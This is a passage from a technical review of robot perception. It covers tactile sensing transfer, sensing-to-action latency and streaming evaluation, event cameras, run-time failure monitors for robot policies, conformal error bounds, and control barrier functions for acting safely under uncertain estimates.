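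*TactileLab* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) instead converts the real sensor's data into the kind its simulator produces. The simulator treats all objects as rigid, which makes it fast. It produces two maps of the contact area, which record for each pixel how deeply the object would sink into the gel and how far that point of the object has moved sideways since the last step. A translation network learns to produce the same maps from pairs of real touch images. For training, a robot presses and slides a real sensor through known movements, and the simulator repeats them.

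Developers who change the sensor can in principle keep the policy and retrain only the translator. Lin and colleagues ran policies trained this way on a pair of robot arms and on a robot hand. However, the simplification means the simulated maps cannot show the early slip at the edge of a soft contact, because points on a rigid object move together.

### When touch makes a robot more robust

Touch helps most when contact reveals something that should change what the robot does next. In the undisturbed pen task, Wistreich and colleagues' policy without touch had learned a fixed movement that nearly always worked. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, as did the policy with the DexSkin touch sensor. When a person turned the pen back, the policy with touch recovered in 19 of 20 trials and the policy without it in none. Neither policy had a camera, which might also have revealed the disturbance.

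Another of their tasks did include a camera. The robot had to close a box with a rubber band, but replace the band first if it was perforated, because a perforated band would snap. Perforated and intact bands were hard to tell apart by sight, and the policy without touch discarded almost all of them. With DexSkin, the robot could feel the tension and chose correctly in 37 of 40 trials.

Adding touch gives less protection when the problem lies in the images. Park and colleagues trained policies to pick up black objects and tested them on white ones of the same shape. Success fell from 83% to 67% with cameras alone, and from 93% to 80% with cameras and raw touch readings. Touch raised success on both colours, but the policy still relied on the cameras to find the object, and its success fell almost as much when the colour changed. A policy without cameras, like the one in *Tac2Real*, is unaffected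 by colour but has no way to find an object on the other side of the table.

A policy given poor touch data can do worse than one given none. Wistreich and colleagues merged DexSkin's readings, which removed the information about where on the finger the pen was pressing, and success in the undisturbed task fell to 12 of 20 attempts. In Yan and colleagues' simulated trials of screwing a nut onto a bolt, a policy without touch succeeded 31.3% of the time, while one trained with Tacchi's unstable gel succeeded only 15.2% of the time. Park and colleagues also tried reducing touch to a yes-or-no contact signal, which should transfer easily between sensors, but success after a change of sensor averaged about 25%, slightly below the camera-only policies. Even their shared representation did worse than cameras alone in five of the 30 combinations of task and sensor change.

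Replacement sensors carry the same risk. With new, uncalibrated DexSkin sensors, the robot turned the pen upright in 13 of 20 trials, fewer than the 19 it managed without touch. The policy had learned to rely on its touch readings and could not detect that the same readings now corresponded to different contacts. After someone swapped the two DIGIT gels, the robot would have done far better with a policy trained without touch.

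## Delay between sensing and acting

A robot can interpret its touch readings correctly and still drop a glass if its fingers tighten too late. Latency is the time between an event and the robot's response to it. Every estimate describes the world when it was measured, so it becomes less accurate as things move.

### Where the time goes

A camera needs time to collect light, and it can't detect something that happens between two exposures until the next one. *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) gives the rate of driver-assistance cameras as 30 to 45 images a second, which leaves gaps of 22 to 33 milliseconds. More time passes while the image travels to a computer, the computer interprets it and chooses an action, and the motors set the robot's mass in motion.

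Recent papers give typical times for the later steps. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) reports timings for a drone that dodges thrown balls. *Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) report computing times for vision-language-action models. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gives measurements of how quickly a computer-controlled Toyota Corolla turns its steering wheel.

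| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | Driver-assistance camera | up to 22–33 ms |
| Transfer | 640 × 480 image, 12 bits per pixel, over a gigabit link (calculated) | 4 ms |
| Computation | Radar drone | 14 ms |
| Computation | ReflexVLA, a small VLA built for speed | 65 ms |
| Computation | π0.5 | about 150 ms |
| Decision | Radar drone, from first tracking the ball to starting to dodge | 61 ms |
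| Motor response | Drone moving out of the way | 330 ms |
| Motor response | Corolla completing 90% of a steering change while rolling | 1.9 s |

Published latencies often cover only the computation. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a policy that runs 32 times a second, or about once every 31 ms, but the timing covers only the period from when the images are on the graphics processor to when the planned movements are ready there. A robot using this policy therefore takes longer than 31 ms to react. *World Tokens* (2026) also leaves image capture, transfer and communication with the robot out of its latency.

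### Stopping a car and holding a glass

A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay τ and brakes with deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

vτ + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop, and each 100 ms of delay before braking adds 1.5 m. If an obstacle comes into view 20.25 m ahead, a car with a 100 ms delay stops just in time. With a 300 ms delay, it has only 15.75 m left for braking and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h).

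Delay accounts for a larger share of stopping distance at low speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 5 m/s, a 100 ms delay adds 0.5 m to a braking distance of 2.1 m.

A dropped object falls gt²/2 in a time t, where g is 9.8 m/s², so it falls about 5 cm in 100 ms and 0.5 mm in 10 ms. A robot that uses its camera to detect a falling glass may wait 33 ms for the next image and compute for another 65 ms, by which time the glass has fallen almost 5 cm. A grip reflex therefore needs a faster loop than vision usually provides. A slipping glass often moves more slowly, though, because friction still carries part of its weight. If friction carries 90%, the glass slides 5 mm in 100 ms.

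### Benchmarks that wait for the answer

A standard detection test compares each output with the labels for the same image, whether the detector took ten milliseconds or a minute. Chen and colleagues point out that most robot simulations also leave out this delay by pausing while the policy computes, and *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) notes that the standard LIBERO test can ignore it too.

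*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests how policies cope with changes to a robot's hardware, reasonably excludes delay in the arm's movements from its score. LIBERO's scenes are nearly still, so the control software can wait for the arm to settle and then request a new plan from the policy. A test of delay would therefore measure the control software instead of the policy. This reasoning holds only if the objects keep still while the robot waits.

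Chen and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, ReflexBench, in which the scene keeps moving while the policy computes. Its six tasks include picking a cube off a conveyor belt and catching a ball. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 36.9% of runs, compared with 96.9% on LIBERO. ReflexBench's tasks are also harder than LIBERO's in other ways, so delay does not explain the whole difference.

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced streaming evaluation, a way to isolate the effect of delay by comparing a detector's most recent output with the objects' actual positions at the moment of scoring. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) illustrates the effect: if a detector is still processing frame 1 when frame 2 arrives, its output for frame 1 may be scored against the objects' positions in frame 3.

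On city driving videos with 30 images a second, average precision fell from 38.0 under ordinary scoring to 6.2 under streaming evaluation. Li, Wang and Ramanan raised it to 17.8 by scheduling the detector better, tracking objects between detections and predicting where they would be when the output was ready. Simulating an unlimited number of graphics processors raised the score only to 20.3. *Chanakya* (2021) explains that extra processors handle more images per second without shortening the time each image takes.

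The best system under streaming evaluation is neither the fastest nor the most accurate, and it sometimes does better by waiting for the next image than by processing the latest one immediately. If the latest image is 30 ms old and the next will arrive in 3 ms, waiting delays the answer by 3 ms, but the information in it will be 30 ms less out of date when it arrives.

*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the method to three-dimensional detection and lets testers adjust the delays to match a particular computer. Both versions use recorded drives, so a late output lowers the score but does not affect what the car does next.

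### How delay limits a drone's speed

*How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019) analyses how fast a robot can safely fly if it refuses to slow down and has to dodge obstacles sideways. If it detects an obstacle at distance R, it has R/v seconds to react and move aside. Moving sideways by a distance r and coming to rest again takes 2√(r/a), where a is the robot's maximum sideways acceleration. The highest safe speed is therefore

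v = R / (τ + 2√(r/a)).

Mandaokar and Rinner apply this formula, with the sensor delays from the 2019 paper, to a drone that detects obstacles at 2 m, has to move 0.8 m aside and can accelerate at 10 m/s².

| Sensor | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Single camera | 26 ms | 3.38 m/s |
| Stereo camera | 17 ms | 3.43 m/s |
| Event camera | 7 ms | 3.49 m/s |

The fastest sensor raises one drone's safe speed by only 3%, because the drone takes 566 ms to dodge. A drone that can accelerate at 200 m/s² dodges in 126 ms, so the same sensor raises its safe speed by 14%. Doubling the detection range doubles the safe speed of either drone.

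Later work added delays that the formula leaves out. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) includes the time a drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024) includes the delay caused by missed detections. If a detector finds an obstacle in 70% of images and its misses are independent, it needs four images to be 99% sure of finding it. That takes 400 ms at 10 images a second and 40 ms at 100. In this analysis, a faster but less accurate vision system raised the theoretical safe speed by about 77%.

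Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that sensing delay does not limit how well their drone dodges a ball, and that detection range, accurate estimates of the ball's speed and the drone's agility matter more. The drone avoided the ball in all 39 untethered outdoor tests, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. But its software aims to start dodging 1.5 seconds before a predicted collision, far earlier than necessary, so these tests are weak evidence of where the limit lies.

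### Event cameras

An event camera has no fixed frame rate. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when its brightness L has changed by more than a set proportion since its last event:

|ln L(now) − ln L(last event)| > C.

If C is 0.2, a pixel responds to an increase of about 22%, whether from 100 photons to 122 or from 10,000 to 12,200. Each event records the pixel's position, the time to within microseconds, and whether the pixel became brighter or darker.

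This design greatly reduces motion blur. It also lets the camera record a much wider range of brightness in one scene, so the camera is less likely than an ordinary one to miss a van in front of a low sun.

But an event camera records little about colour and texture, and almost nothing when neither the camera nor the scene moves. A faint edge may also fail to trigger it. If Musk's grey kitten is 10% brighter than the tarmac, for example, it would stay below the 22% threshold. On a fast-moving car, the camera can produce more events than the cable can carry, so some are lost, according to *Real-world Latency Analysis of Vehicular Visible Light Communication with Multiple LED Transmitters* (2026). *The EventCV Library for Event-Based Robotic Vision* (Hines, Milford and Fischer, 2026) reports that these cameras also lack plug-and-play drivers and that their recordings come in incompatible file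 formats.

Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary one that takes 20 images a second. One network processes each image, and another updates the detections as events arrive. Together, the two cameras register a change within 0.2 ms, as fast as a camera taking 5,000 images a second, but produce only 4% more data than one taking 45 images a second. The 0.2 ms excludes computation time. The second network needs roughly a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic of comparable methods but runs only 3.7 times as fast, because current processors are poorly suited to handling events one by one.

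On recorded drives, the combined detector stayed accurate throughout the 50 ms between images. A detector that used only the last image lost 10.8 points of mean average precision by the end of the gap, or 6.4 if it assumed that objects kept moving in a straight line. But a detector using an ordinary camera that takes 120 images a second loses only 0.7 points between images. The combination's main advantage over such a camera is that it produces 59% less data. The test excluded objects that appeared or disappeared between images, so it did not measure how much sooner the system detects a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

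Event cameras have also worked on moving robots. In 2020, a drone at the University of Zurich reacted to incoming objects in as little as 3.5 ms and detected them more than 90% of the time indoors and outdoors, according to AIN's *Swiss Researchers Develop Fast 'Detect and Avoid' Tech* (2020). In *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), Shou, Ren and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and flew a real drone around obstacles without retraining it, in light as dim as 5.8 lux, roughly that of a poorly lit street. *E-CHUM* (2025), a survey of event cameras for monitoring people and cities, describes large road datasets that include night driving. These results are encouraging about darkness and speed but don't include a failure rate for a car in traffic. *Event-based SLAM Benchmark for High-Speed Maneuvers* (2026), which uses data recorded on a drone,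 a robot arm and a wheeled vehicle, concludes that tracking a robot's own position during violent manoeuvres is still not fully solved.

### Running slow policies on moving robots

VLAs cope with their long computing times mainly by planning several movements at once, in action chunks. The version of π0.5 in *Same Path, Less Time* plans 50 movements of 50 ms each, or 2.5 seconds in total. If the robot carries out the whole chunk, its last movement depends on an image that is about 2.5 seconds old. A cup on a conveyor belt running at 20 cm per second would have moved half a metre by then.

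The robot can discard most of a chunk of planned movements and plan again sooner. While the policy computes, it can stand still or continue with the old chunk. Chen and colleagues compared both options with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (VLA). Continuing worked better when the policy planned often, but standing still worked better when it planned rarely, because if the robot kept moving, the new movements no longer matched the scene. They got good results by planning eight movements and carrying out two before planning again.

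Successive chunks can conflict, for example if one passes an obstacle on the left and the next on the right. A method called real-time chunking makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the movements already under way. According to *Same Path, Less Time*, the extra computation raises π0.5's delay from three control steps to six, or about 300 ms.

A policy can also compensate for delay by predicting how the scene will change, as WAMs do. On ReflexBench's conveyor task, training a policy to predict features of future images raised its success rate from 36.8% to 62.8%. Adding the previous image as input raised it to 71.7%, and cutting the computing time from 125 to 65 ms raised it to 73.8%. The last gain, 2.1 points, is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.1 points across three runs, though Chen and colleagues consider it evidence that low latency is important. Prediction has limits, since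 the same policy caught only 7.3% of the balls in the catching task.

On a real arm, the finished policy picked up the object from a conveyor belt in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for SmolVLA.

General-purpose AI models are far slower. When Ramabadran and colleagues had four of them steer a real car around a car park, the median time before each driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. With GPT-6 Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between capturing an image and receiving the command that followed. Stopping the car while the model generates a command avoids this, but the steering then responds more slowly. From a standstill, the wheel took 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change, about twice as long as when the car was rolling.

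### Fast reflexes below a slow policy

Engineers can also put a simpler, faster controller beneath the policy. The policy determines how the robot picks up the glass, and the controller adjusts the grip between the policy's outputs. *FORTH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy that runs 30 times a second with a grip controller that runs 500 times a second.

The controller monitors the ratio of sideways force to pressing force. It learns the normal range from successful grasps and tightens the grip, up to a fixed limit, when two readings in a row exceed the average by more than three standard deviations. In tests with a soft-walled box, it monitors how fast the finger slides over the surface instead.

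The controller in *FORTH* responded 6 ms after slip began, and even a freely falling glass would drop only 0.2 mm in that time. The 6 ms figure appears to come from simulation, since the paper describes no grasp by a physical robot. A real hand would add any sensor, cable and motor delays that the simulation leaves out.

The controller's limit on force, which prevented the fingers from crushing the object, mattered more to its success than its speed. In one simulated test, it recovered the object in all 160 runs, compared with 68 for a constant grip, and the same control rule did equally well at 500, 25 and 15 updates a second. The melting-ice experiment in ARIA's interview is consistent with this conclusion. At 15 updates a second, a glass slides only about 2 mm between updates if friction still supports 90% of its weight.

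False alarms may be a bigger problem on real hardware than in simulation. In 1,920 simulated runs, the controller raised no false alarms before slip began. On recordings from real sensors, its false-alarm rate was 2.4% to 3.1%, because each sensor's readings have a slightly different offset.

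## Detecting at run time that perception has failed

The grip controller in *FORTH* uses a simple run-time monitor to react when a ratio of forces leaves its normal range. Monitors for vision systems and policies work in much the same way. Often several times a second, they compute a score from sensor readings, the perception system's estimates, the network's internal values or a policy's proposed movements, and they raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop, slow down or ask a person for help.

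A monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error while a robot is working, because it doesn't have the image labels that a benchmark uses to check estimates.

### Signs that an estimate is wrong

| Signal | Example of a warning | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | The detector gives its best answer a low probability | Confident mistakes |
| Distance from the training data | The image's features lie far from those of the training images | Familiar-looking scenes that need a new movement |
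| Disagreement between models or sensors | Camera and lidar put the edge of the road in different places | Errors with a shared cause |
| Consistency over time and with physics | A tracked car vanishes for one image | Errors that stay the same |
| A second model's judgement | A vision-language model reports that the grasp missed | Small visual differences |

A detector's confidence score takes almost no extra computing, but checking it raises no alarm when the detector labels a sofa as a car with 87% confidence. Comparing several separately trained networks gives a better signal, because their outputs often differ on unfamiliar inputs. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, report strong results for such ensembles, though running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

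A monitor usually measures how far an input is from the training data by comparing the network's internal values instead of raw pixels. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that records which artificial neurons are active during training and flags an input that produces a very different pattern.

Consistency checks need no second network. One system in the survey looks for objects that the detector finds in the left camera's image but not in the right one's, or in one frame but not the next. Checks can also use physical limits on motion. If a tracked car moves 3 metres sideways between images taken 33 milliseconds apart, its speed would have to be about 90 metres per second, so at least one of the two positions is wrong. But these checks can miss an error that is the same in every image, as when a depth camera pointed at a glass reports the wall behind it each time.

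A policy's consecutive plans can also contradict each other. In the setup that *FailureSpot* (2026) describes, π0 plans 50 movements, carries out five and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap by 45 movements. If the plans differ greatly where they overlap, this suggests that the policy is uncertain. This check does not work for OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time, and it would probably miss the failure when a policy steadily moves the robot toward the wrong object.

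Developers can also record when the main network succeeds and when it fails, then train a second network as a monitor to tell the two apart. Rahman and colleagues also describe a robot that was allowed to drive itself only in places where its pedestrian detector had worked well on earlier visits.

### Unusual input and task failure

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should predict whether the whole system, including the planner and the controller, is about to perform badly. In their example, a delivery drone will probably be fine if its detector misses an unfamiliar bird far away, but it may crash if the detector misses a nearby tree. A monitor that only measures how unusual an image is could raise an alarm for the bird but not for the tree.

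The harm from an error also depends on how long it lasts. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and taking 30 images a second travels 33 centimetres during one missed detection and 10 metres during 30 in a row. Long runs of misses are more likely than one would expect from an average error rate, because training mixes images from many trips, while a single flight may take place entirely at night.

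Perception can also fail on familiar input. In the *LIBERO-VPro* tests, when testers put a different object in the target's usual place, policies reached for that object instead of the target. Both objects were in plain view, and a monitor that checked only for unfamiliar objects might not have detected the failure.

The argument is convincing about what a monitor should achieve, but predicting task failure is harder than detecting unusual input. A monitor that predicts failure has to represent the task and usually needs examples of failure, whereas a detector of unusual input needs only normal data and can be ready before the first accident. To ignore the bird, the drone also has to estimate how far away the bird is, and that estimate may be wrong. Sinha and colleagues accept that measuring a model's uncertainty about its input is an important first step.

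### Conformal prediction

All these scores need a threshold. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a bound that holds with a chosen probability, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. For example, the kitchen robot's developers could use it to bound the error in the robot's estimate of the distance to a glass, accepting a 5% chance that the error exceeds the bound.

1. They fix the estimator and stop training it.
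2. They measure 99 glasses that played no part in training, and record the error of each estimate.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the error at position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where N is the number of past errors, α is the allowed failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

If the 95th smallest error is 22 mm, the robot treats the next glass as being within 22 mm of its estimate.

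If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list of old and new errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This works for any estimator and any pattern of errors, though a bad estimator gets a wide bound. With fewer than 19 past errors, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite bound at the 5% level.

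The guarantee is that the next error stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%, averaged over possible sets of 99 past cases and possible new cases. For any one set of 99 errors, the true probability is typically within about two percentage points of 95%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of case separately. If 3% of glasses are wet, the bound can fail for every wet glass and still hold for 95% of all glasses.

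The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. New conditions break this requirement. Suppose errors exceed the bound in 4.6% of clear-air images and 45% of foggy ones. If 1% of images are foggy, the overall rate is 5.0%, which matches the guarantee. At a harbour where 20% are foggy, the rate rises to 12.7%, even with the same formula and bound.

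A robot's own behaviour can also break the condition. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's data are not exchangeable, because each situation depends on earlier situations and actions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a robot can also invalidate a bound by acting on it. If a car measures how pedestrians cross in front of it when it drives slowly, then uses the resulting bound to drive faster, the pedestrians may behave differently and the bound may no longer hold.

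### Bounds that allow for some change

Ordinary conformal prediction often uses one bound for every case. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network to widen the bound in difficult places, such as narrow passages, and tighten it elsewhere. They tested it on simulated robots with faults that included hidden obstacles, errors in the robot's position estimate and lidar that missed glass. The robots reached their goals in 91.5% of runs, compared with 87.8% with a fixed bound, and took shorter detours. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, so the method does not protect the bound against new conditions.

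Robust conformal prediction adds a margin for a limited change in conditions. The method in *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to specify a measurable quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial errors for the current value of that quantity, and the method widens the error bound to allow for the model's inaccuracy. In a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, the widened bounds met the 90% target in all ten test settings, including five that were not in the generative model's training data. A bound computed from one fixed dataset led to more collisions.

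The size of the change must be known or estimated, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is impossible without prior knowledge. If they have no data for a setting, they use data from the most similar settings they know. That is reasonable for traffic a little denser than before, but not for a kind of obstacle that nobody has recorded.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with changes that the robot causes by assuming a known limit on how strongly other people react to it. If a pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 m/s² change in the car's acceleration, a change of 0.2 m/s² adds 10 cm to the bound. The car must also start with a bound that is already safe, and collect new data after each change in its behaviour. For a 5% failure rate and 95% confidence that the recorded data are not misleading, their formula needs at least about 600 runs to give a usable bound.

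Adaptive methods widen the bound after errors and narrow it when there are none. Gonzales and colleagues warn that one such method guarantees only the average rate of violations over time. A 5% average allows three minutes of violations in an hour, and all three could occur in the same patch of fog. Their own method aims for a guarantee at each moment, and gives past data different weights to account for dependence between successive moments. Its proof assumes prediction errors have a finite limit.

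### False alarms, missed failures and warning time

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of checks on a healthy system give a false alarm, the monitor raises about 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If the checks were independent, about 26% of successful 30-second runs would contain at least one false alarm. Reducing false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003% per check.

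Errors in successive checks are correlated, because a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. The 36 false alarms may therefore come in a few bursts. Bursts are easier to tolerate, but they weaken the common remedy of waiting for several alarms in a row. At this rate, three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if the checks were independent, but a single shadow can cause all three. Waiting for two more checks also delays the response to a real failure by 0.2 seconds.

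Another remedy is to set the threshold for whole runs. Developers take the largest deviation in each successful run and apply conformal prediction to those maxima, so the allowed rate of false alarms applies to runs instead of single checks. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on simulated runs of OpenVLA. Thresholds for whole runs raised balanced accuracy from 61.8% to 74.4%. This measure averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, and guessing scores 50%. But alarms in failed runs came later, on average 45% of the way through instead of 15%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

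Liu and colleagues also had a vision-language model mark roughly when each failure began. Their results show that a high detection rate can leave out a lot about how well a detector works.

| Monitor | Policy | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | OpenVLA | 68% | 7% | 49% after the failure began |
| ReAP | OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 8% before |
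| Diff-DAgger | π0 | 99% | 93% | 12% before |
| RND | π0 | 84% | 9% | 4% after |
| ReAP | π0 | 78% | 5% | 5% before |

(The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies. All figures are averages over five threshold settings, and the alarm times cover only the failures that were caught.)

Diff-DAgger catches almost every failure and warns early because it raises an alarm in almost every run. FIPER's alarms on OpenVLA are usually right, but they come too late to prevent a failure such as a dropped glass. Tesla's degradation detector was also too late in some crashes, giving its alert only just before impact.

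When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If a robot fails in one run out of 100, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the monitor will give about one correct alarm and five false ones in 100 runs. Many tests don't reveal this problem because they use policies that fail often. In *ReAP*'s real-robot tests, the policies failed in 25% to 50% of runs.

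How much warning is needed depends on how long the response takes. One second is enough for a hand that can tighten its grip in 100 milliseconds, but not for a person who has to walk over. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore proposes evaluating a monitor together with the action its alarm triggers, by restoring the robot to its state at the moment of the alarm and testing whether that action helps. A monitor's errors are also harder to count once its alarms trigger actions. If the robot stops and no failure follows, the alarm may have been false or the stop may have prevented a failure, so Gao and colleagues caution against counting the alarm as false on that basis alone.

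### Monitors for learned policies on real robots

Liu and colleagues ran seven monitors on the same recordings of a two-armed robot controlled by π0.5, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. Because the recordings were the same, differences between the monitors' results don't come from the robot, the objects or luck. The results for four of the seven monitors show how much performance depends on the task.

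| Monitor | Main signal | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | Distance from successful runs | 65.0% | 89.3% | 63.2% |
| FIPER | Unusual observations and uncertain actions | 51.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| SAFE-MLP | The policy's internal numbers | 68.8% | 89.2% | 68.1% |
| ReAP | Current images and predicted results of the planned movements | 71.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

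(The figures are balanced accuracies.)

FIPER is no better than guessing on cloth but ties for first place on cubes. ReAP is the most consistent, though its lead over LogpZO and SAFE-MLP on plates is far too small to be meaningful with 40 runs. ReAP combines two networks. One learns from successful and failed runs to recognise signs of failure in the current images. The other predicts the first network's internal values after the planned movements, so ReAP can raise an alarm before the robot moves. The first network takes about 10 milliseconds, and the second adds about 14 to the policy's own computing time. Diff-DAgger takes 776 milliseconds, which is too slow for fast failures such as a falling glass.

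Each real-robot version of ReAP was trained on runs of the same task and policy that it was tested on, so the test failures were probably similar to those in its training data.

In *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model monitored the camera images while two arms packed reels, and started a recovery routine when it detected a failure. In 40 real trials, it caught 15 of 18 failures and never started a recovery by mistake, though 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-recovery rate as high as about 7% per trial. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15 detected failures and completed 35 trials. The model needs 180 to 200 milliseconds for each judgement, in which time a dropped glass falls 16 to 20 cm, so it is better suited to detecting a missed grasp than to preventing a drop.

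This monitor had also been trained on its task. General-purpose models are an alternative that needs little or no such training. Ajith and colleagues gave Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google model for robots, a few labelled examples and tested it on recordings of four tasks. It identified the current stage of the task correctly in 74.7% of cases, compared with 93.6% for their own model, which was trained on 100 labelled runs. On a measure of failure detection that rewards ranking real failures above false alarms, Gemini scored 32.5% and their model scored 72.0%.

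Most monitors output only a score, so an engineer learns that something is wrong but not what. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split a policy's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They name a feature, for example "gripper near the bowl", if it is active almost only when that description is true, and check the name on new runs. If a gripper closes short of a bowl while the feature for closing is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not, their monitor, MIND, reports a decision to close too early. Someone watching the robot could not distinguish this from a wrong estimate of the bowl's position.

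Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND with three policies in simulation and with π0.5 on a real robot, and found that named features did not make its alarms less accurate. For π0.5, the named features scored 0.991 on a measure of how well a monitor separates failure from success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The policy's original internal numbers scored 0.988 and produced twice as many false alarms.

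Monitors can become much less reliable when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a SAFE monitor on a real arm in conditions that differed from its training and calibration, with new objects, clutter and different lighting. With π0 as the policy, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.41. Raising an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73 because π0 failed in more than half the runs, though constant alarms would be useless in practice. The monitor's score is also an average over nine thresholds, some of them very strict. Even so, thresholds based on the original conditions were clearly unreliable in the new ones.

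Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with altered scenes and instructions to both training and calibration, which raised the score to 0.54. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for a detector that always raises an alarm. This remedy has the same limit as varied training for vision systems, because someone has to guess which changes the robot will meet.

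New tasks were difficult for every type of monitor that Liu and colleagues tried. They trained six monitors on seven simulated tasks and tested them on three others. Balanced accuracy was 59% to 68%, even though they set the thresholds using runs of the new tasks. LogpZO and RND learn only from successful runs, so they don't need examples of the right kinds of failure, but they did no better than the rest, at 59% and 66% respectively.

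## Choosing safe actions when perception is uncertain

A monitor's alarm helps only if the robot can still act safely when the alarm sounds. The robot can also slow down or keep its distance before any alarm, whenever its estimates might be wrong.

### From an error bound to a speed limit

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and measures the distance as d. A simple rule limits its speed v:

v ≤ k(d − e − m).

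Here e is the error bound, the most by which the measured distance may exceed the true one (developers can derive it from past errors, for example with conformal prediction). The margin m is the gap the robot should keep from the wall, and k sets how quickly it may use up the remaining distance. Take k = 1 per second, d = 2 m and m = 0.5 m. With e = 0 the robot may drive at 1.5 m/s, with e = 0.3 m only at 1.2 m/s, and with e = 1.5 m it must stop. (A real robot also has to allow for its latency and braking distance.)

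The rule fails if e is too small. Suppose the "wall" is a glass door and the depth camera measures the distance to the back of the room, 3 m behind it. With e = 0.3 m, the rule still allows 2.2 m/s when the robot hits the glass.

Engineers generalise this rule with a control barrier function, a function h that is non-negative while the robot is safe. For the wall, h = d − m. Let x be the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and u the command to its motors. The state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the change that happens without a command and g is the effect of the command. The barrier condition is

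∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The gradient ∇h describes how h changes with the state, so the left side is the rate at which h changes over time. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition therefore allows h to fall quickly far from danger but not to fall at all at the edge of the safe region. A safety filter takes the command from a planner or policy and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

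The robot knows only an estimate x̂ of its state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore tighten the condition:

∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The estimate x̂ is at most ε away from x, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the maximum rates at which ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g change with the state. Multiplied by ε, they give the most that an estimation error can change the condition. For the wall, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is k, so the condition reduces to the speed rule with e = ε.

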